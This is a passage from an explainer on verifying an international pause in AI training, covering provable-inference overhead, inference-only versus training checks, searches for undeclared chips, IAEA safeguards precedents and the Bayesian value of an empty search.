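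*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. The tests compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover needed about 72 times as much GPU time across all runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

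One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes around nine seconds. The proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread. Before the first proof, the developer has to make a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

Proving every reply would be absurdly expensive, since a service that occupies 1,000 chips would need more than 70,000 others for the proofs. But a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample after the replies have gone out:

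| Share of replies proved | Extra GPU time at 72 times | Extra GPU time at 94 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.72% | 0.94% |

Proving one reply in 10,000 would fit within MIRI's ideal budget of 1%. A service with ten million requests a day would need 1,000 proofs a day. If each covered 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce them in under three hours. A computer with 24 threads, each checking a different proof, could check them all in about 15 minutes. This makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical for a pause, at least for inference, and weakens MIRI's reason for preferring the sealed room, which was that the proofs were immature.

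One remaining problem is length, because AI agents often work with texts hundreds of times longer than 1,024 tokens. A proof requested afterwards also has to reproduce the reply the customer already received, so it may run into the same rounding problem as a rerun. Finally, each proof covers only one reply from one model. Without taps, a developer could prove every reply it chose to mention and leave out everything else, just as it could with proof-of-learning.

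A state that relied on FlashProve would also have to trust the software. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements. It also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The code that produces the proofs has had no formal checking. This should worry the developer more than the state, because an error there could leak the developer's secrets but shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false proof.

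### Whether to verify inference first

Some people want to concentrate on verifying inference because it now looks achievable. Amodo, a developer of verification tools, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that a country might prove, for example, that certain computing serves "only" inference. Lui (2026) says in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that the verification plan of *AI 2040* recommends establishing inference-only verification first and verified training afterwards.

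The technical case for this order is strong. The sealed room can rerun an answer using the customer's text, a short log and a permitted model that it keeps loaded. To rerun a training step, it needs the exact weights and optimizer running averages from that moment. At the common 16 bytes per weight, these take up 1.6 TB for a model with 100 billion weights, and every sampled step needs its own copy. The list of permitted models also stays fixed during a pause on all training, whereas every training step creates a new model.

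Inference-only verification would also help sooner. It would let a country stop training without taking its hospitals, companies and government offices offline. If David (in Somerville) is right that a treaty becomes cheaper and more likely as the tools get closer to ready, delaying the easier tool until the harder one is finished would be a mistake.

Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She doesn't consider it useless, and she isn't calling for a rush into training verification, which she describes as arguably more demanding. But unlike an inference-only system, training verification would allow some training to continue under agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOP.

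The pauses of 2026 support her caution. An inference-only check could not have confirmed OpenAI's August pause, because the smaller training runs that the company continued would have counted as violations. Governments with only this tool would have to either ban all training on the monitored chips, including training for safety research, or allow some training that nobody could verify.

An inference-only check also relies on distinguishing inference from training, which is harder for reinforcement learning because it consists largely of inference.

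As a compromise, a developer could dedicate some data centers to inference, accept strict limits on what enters and leaves them, and do its permitted training elsewhere under closer inspection. In Dean and Larsen's example, up to 51% of the company's computing would fall under the simpler inference checks, and the rest would need the closer inspection. Building the inference checks first makes sense under that plan, but the training checks would have to be ready before the agreement allowed any training.

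## Searching for undeclared chips, and what an empty search is worth

Inspectors can fill a chip's memory, measure its current or rerun its work only if they know where the chip is. Chips that a developer leaves off its list escape these checks, so their full capacity could go to hidden training. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. If the parties to a pause tolerate 10²³ FLOP of undeclared training, about 32 missing chips could reach that limit in the same 90 days.

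In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. The proposals deal mostly with controlling known facilities and less with finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less computing.

### Following chips from the factory

A verifier can follow chips from the factory or look for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on following the chips, because developers are getting better at training a single model across many sites, so there may be no one large building to find, and because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Koopmanschap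 and Barten add that three companies make the special memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

The verifier starts with the factory's output and tries to locate every chip. In an example from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so chips were, or that anyone broke the law. But an inspector can ask about them, and even a perfect check of the 86,000 would not have revealed that they were missing from the count.

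Public records can reveal much smaller numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Governments can also track shipments. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes location devices that US authorities hid in selected shipments they were investigating.

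A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key and answers from elsewhere. It also works only on chips that reply, so it helps keep a list of chips accurate but can't find a chip that was never on it.

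New chips are easier to follow than old ones. If monitors track every chip from the day it leaves the factory, then apart from thefts, only chips that already existed when the agreement began can be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the verifier would then have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Starting early would help a great deal, because new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, by Epoch AI's calculation.

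### Looking for buildings

Large data centers need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this equipment becomes less noticeable as a site gets smaller. They measured sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a site's chips. The last column of the table uses the same speed as above.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an outside observer can see | Possible training in 90 days |
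|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building this small | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |

A program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could do more training in 90 days than Google's PaLM needed.

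Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

Images can also help check whether a declared site is as large as its owner says. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts and measures cooling fans to estimate a site's power use. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, so a site that appears to need 10 MW might need from 5 to 20 MW.

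All these figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Relying on people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people and need no new hardware: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

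Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. A state would choose those 20 carefully, so the true chance could be lower.

Spreading chips over many small sites makes them harder to see from above, but it requires more people. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the secret project needs tens of thousands of small installations and technicians to visit each one. MIRI argues that the organizers could never be sure everyone would stay silent, especially if the treaty rewarded and protected people who came forward. This argument is persuasive for a project that large, but much less so for a few hundred chips in one building.

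A scholar writing for Good Authority calculated that British and US intelligence estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. The reliability of a search therefore depends a good deal on who conducts it.

Counting a rival's chips is a different task from judging whether it has a weapons program. Discussions of verification sometimes cite a median error of about 15% for intelligence estimates of military stocks. Supporting that figure would require a list of past estimates and the true numbers, which is hard to compile. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalled trying to score US estimates statistically and finding it impossible. Many estimates concerned events that never happened, and others were partly right. In Smith's example, analysts predict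 500 missiles and the true number is 510. Most people would ignore that error, but it isn't clear how large an error would make the estimate wrong. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes other early US attempts to assess accuracy, including a growing number of reviews of past estimates in the early 1950s.

The 15% figure therefore shouldn't set the margin in an agreement unless someone can produce the estimates behind it. Even if the figure is right, an error of that size is far too large for a pause, since it amounts to 150,000 chips for a country with a million.

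### Estimates of what could stay hidden

Several groups published estimates in 2026 that bear on how many chips a verifier might miss. The table converts each estimate into an amount of training, using the same speed as above. Where a source gives a percentage, the table applies it to a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | What it estimates | H100-equivalents | Possible training in 90 days |
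|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that remain unaccounted for after likely tracing | About 1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 9 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| AI Futures Project | Existing chips that a joint US–Chinese search would miss (1.5%) | About 300,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert without the US getting clear evidence (0.1% to 1.4%) | 20,000 to 280,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

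Koopmanschap and Barten started with data linking 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to known companies. They think much of the rest could also be traced, leaving roughly a million untraced. These chips probably belong to many owners, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster than to a forecast of it.

Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. China could declare these chips under a future agreement, so they wouldn't necessarily be hidden from a verifier, but the smuggling shows how many chips can get past existing controls. The main uncertainty in the estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators have discovered, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 80%.

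The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that a search could find 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the 0.1% to 1.4% range, an 80% interval that assumes competent US enforcement and a Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal. Its median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario's agreement begins when the world has many more chips. A reply adds that this figure doesn't allow for the chance that someone later discovers the project. Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare, but they are summarizing the same plan, so their figure is not independent support.

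Even the world total of AI chips is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its count by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was about as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Every figure in the table is far above the 32 chips that would use up the tolerance of 10²³ FLOP. Searches of this quality could help show that a rival has no secret project on the scale of a leading developer's, but they could not show that the rival did no training.

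### How nuclear inspectors came to search

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons, has faced this problem for decades. INFCIRC/153, the model for its standard agreements since the early 1970s, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but before 1991 inspectors concentrated on the material states declared. They counted items, took samples, sealed containers and compared the results with the operator's books. They aimed to notice in time if a state diverted a "significant quantity", such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

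Iraq passed these inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research center where the IAEA had been checking declared material. Checking that material more often would not have revealed the program.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it have to report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. They compare what they find with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments.

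If a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, the agency must have found no sign that declared material was diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities. For states without this conclusion, its yearly finding covers only declared material. In each year of the early 2020s, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for a little over 70 of the more than 130 states with both agreements. It was still evaluating the others. The agency reviews the conclusion every year because an empty search cannot show what a state does afterwards.

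*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the IAEA's chance of detecting a secret weapons effort at about 90%. It lists four efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. These cases can't confirm the 90%, because nobody knows how many efforts remain secret. If there were no others, the detection rate was 100%, but if there were four more, it was 50%. Routine inspections also didn't uncover all four. An Iranian opposition group publicized Iran's hidden facilities in 2002, and Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, before the IAEA had visited it.

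### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa is the best example of checking, after the fact, whether a declaration is complete. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program only in 1993.

The IAEA had to establish that South Africa had not kept any weapons material. Its inspectors used years of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant could have made, then compared this with the declared stock. The uranium accounts showed apparent discrepancies at first, partly because it was hard to estimate how much had ended up in the plant's waste. The government let inspectors visit former weapons sites and interview people who had worked on the program. In 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that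 the inventory was incomplete.

The method is much like compute accounting. It succeeded because South Africa had kept the records, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

Iraq had a much harder time showing that it had disarmed. In 1991 it had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present, and it could not fully document their destruction. In December 2002, under pressure from the UN Security Council, it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The following March, after three months of inspections, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, which the US had set up to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant stocks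 of chemical or biological weapons.

A developer that scraps or sells chips before a pause could end up in Iraq's position. If nobody recorded the serial numbers and watched the chips being crushed, the verifier will have to treat them as missing. The parties should therefore agree not to remove any chip from the list without a witness.

### Where the comparison with chips holds

Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal and sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in inventories at some 560 facilities. In its hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips, a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. To have a 90% chance of catching one, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, roughly comparable to the IAEA's current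 workload. But this assumes that inspectors can sample from all 2.5 billion chips, including those used for the violation.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but a secret factory for leading AI chips would be extremely hard to build. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for the next few years.

The comparison fails in other respects. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that inspectors can find years later, but training leaves no similar trace. Once the developer has wiped or removed the chips, inspectors who come later may find only an empty room with a large power supply.

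The amount of computing that inspectors need to look for also changes, because better training methods keep reducing how much is needed for a given ability, whereas physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. A search that could find every dangerous site this year might miss some in three years. Finally, inspectors could weigh South Africa's uranium because it could be in only one place at a time. A secretly trained model is a file that can be copied, so finding one copy doesn't show that there are no others.

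### What finding nothing is worth

An empty search should lower a verifier's suspicion by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to catch cheating. Suppose the developer cheats in 100 of 1,000 pauses, or 10%. A search that catches 90% of cheating and never accuses an honest developer finds nothing in 910 pauses, the 900 honest ones and the ten in which it missed cheating. After an empty search, the chance that the developer cheated is therefore 10 ÷ 910, or about 1.1%. If the search catches only half of all cheating, it misses 50 cases, and the chance is 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3%.

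In general, if c is the chance of cheating before the search and d is the chance that the search would detect it,

chance of cheating after finding nothing = c(1 − d) ÷ [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of cheating before the search | After an empty search that catches 50% | After an empty search that catches 90% |
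|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

The bottom row helps explain why the inspections in Iraq did not settle the argument. A government that was 90% sure Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspectors would miss them half the time, would still have been 82% sure after the inspectors found nothing. Iraq's record of deceiving inspectors gave people who doubted the inspections a reason both to think hidden weapons were likely before the search and to distrust the search itself.

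The value of d also depends on the size of the site the verifier is looking for. A search that would catch 90% of sites with 100,000 chips might catch only 5% of sites with 1,000. If the verifier initially put the probability of either kind of site at 10%, finding nothing would lower it to 1.1% for the large site but only to 9.5% for the small one. A verifier that reports an empty search should therefore state the size of site it could have found.

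Nobody can measure d on real secret sites, since the undiscovered ones don't appear in the data. But governments could test a search team on sites they know about and the team doesn't. Clymer's test was of this kind, although the data centers' owners had made no special effort to hide them. A more realistic trial would include some sites that a second team had tried to hide.

### Layers that fail together

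Combining several kinds of search can make an empty result much stronger evidence if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of six kinds of search has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site. If they are independent, all six will miss it only 1 time in 64, and finding nothing lowers a 10% probability that a hidden site exists to about 0.2%.

Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that a single cause defeats all six layers at once, for example because the state controls the factory records, the power company and the inspectors' movements. Each layer still detects half of all hidden sites on average, but the six together miss about 20%. An empty search then lowers the suspicion only to 2.2%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. Adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly lower it further.

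Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which seems fair for technical devices and human sources, but searches based on records are more likely to overlap. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China. The medians were close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent counts. For a pause, a source that the suspected state can't influence, such as another country's satellites, is probably more useful than a third set of records from inside that state.

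### When the risk of discovery deters

A search can also stop cheating before it starts. Let G be what a developer gains by cheating undetected and P the penalty if the verifier catches it, both compared with complying. If the developer cares only about the average result, it will comply when

d × P > (1 − d) × G, or d > G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, the verifier needs a detection chance above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain, and rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

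This makes checks work better on companies, which have customers, investors and licenses to lose. A state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage may doubt that anyone could punish it afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that threats between rival states will not work unless each can reliably observe the other's projects.

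False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If an honest developer has a chance f of being punished by mistake, complying is no longer free, and the condition becomes

d > (G + f × P) ÷ (G + P)

With equal gain and penalty and a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, the detection chance has to exceed 55% instead of 50%.

### Agreeing on the response to an alarm

Even a good search will raise many false alarms, as current sensors already do on idle chips. If the search in the earlier example of 1,000 pauses also wrongly flags 10% of honest developers, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a flagged developer has only an even chance of being a cheater. The odds are far worse for individual buildings. If one of 30,000 data centers is secretly training and a method wrongly flags 1% of the rest, inspectors will have about 300 innocent sites to visit.

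The parties should agree beforehand how to investigate, as with alarms on idle chips. Otherwise each side will argue for the rules that suit it once it knows who is under suspicion. MIRI proposes challenge inspections, which would let the US or China demand access to a site it suspects. The agreement would have to specify how soon inspectors may enter, what the owner may keep covered, and which findings would end the investigation. It could also make refusing entry a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

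Such rules can turn an ambiguous laboratory result into a formal finding even when inspectors never get into the suspected sites, as happened with North Korea. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April, the IAEA's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement.

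Two months would be much too slow for a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August. Because training leaves little behind, inspectors would need to reach a suspected site within hours or days, while the chips were still there and running.
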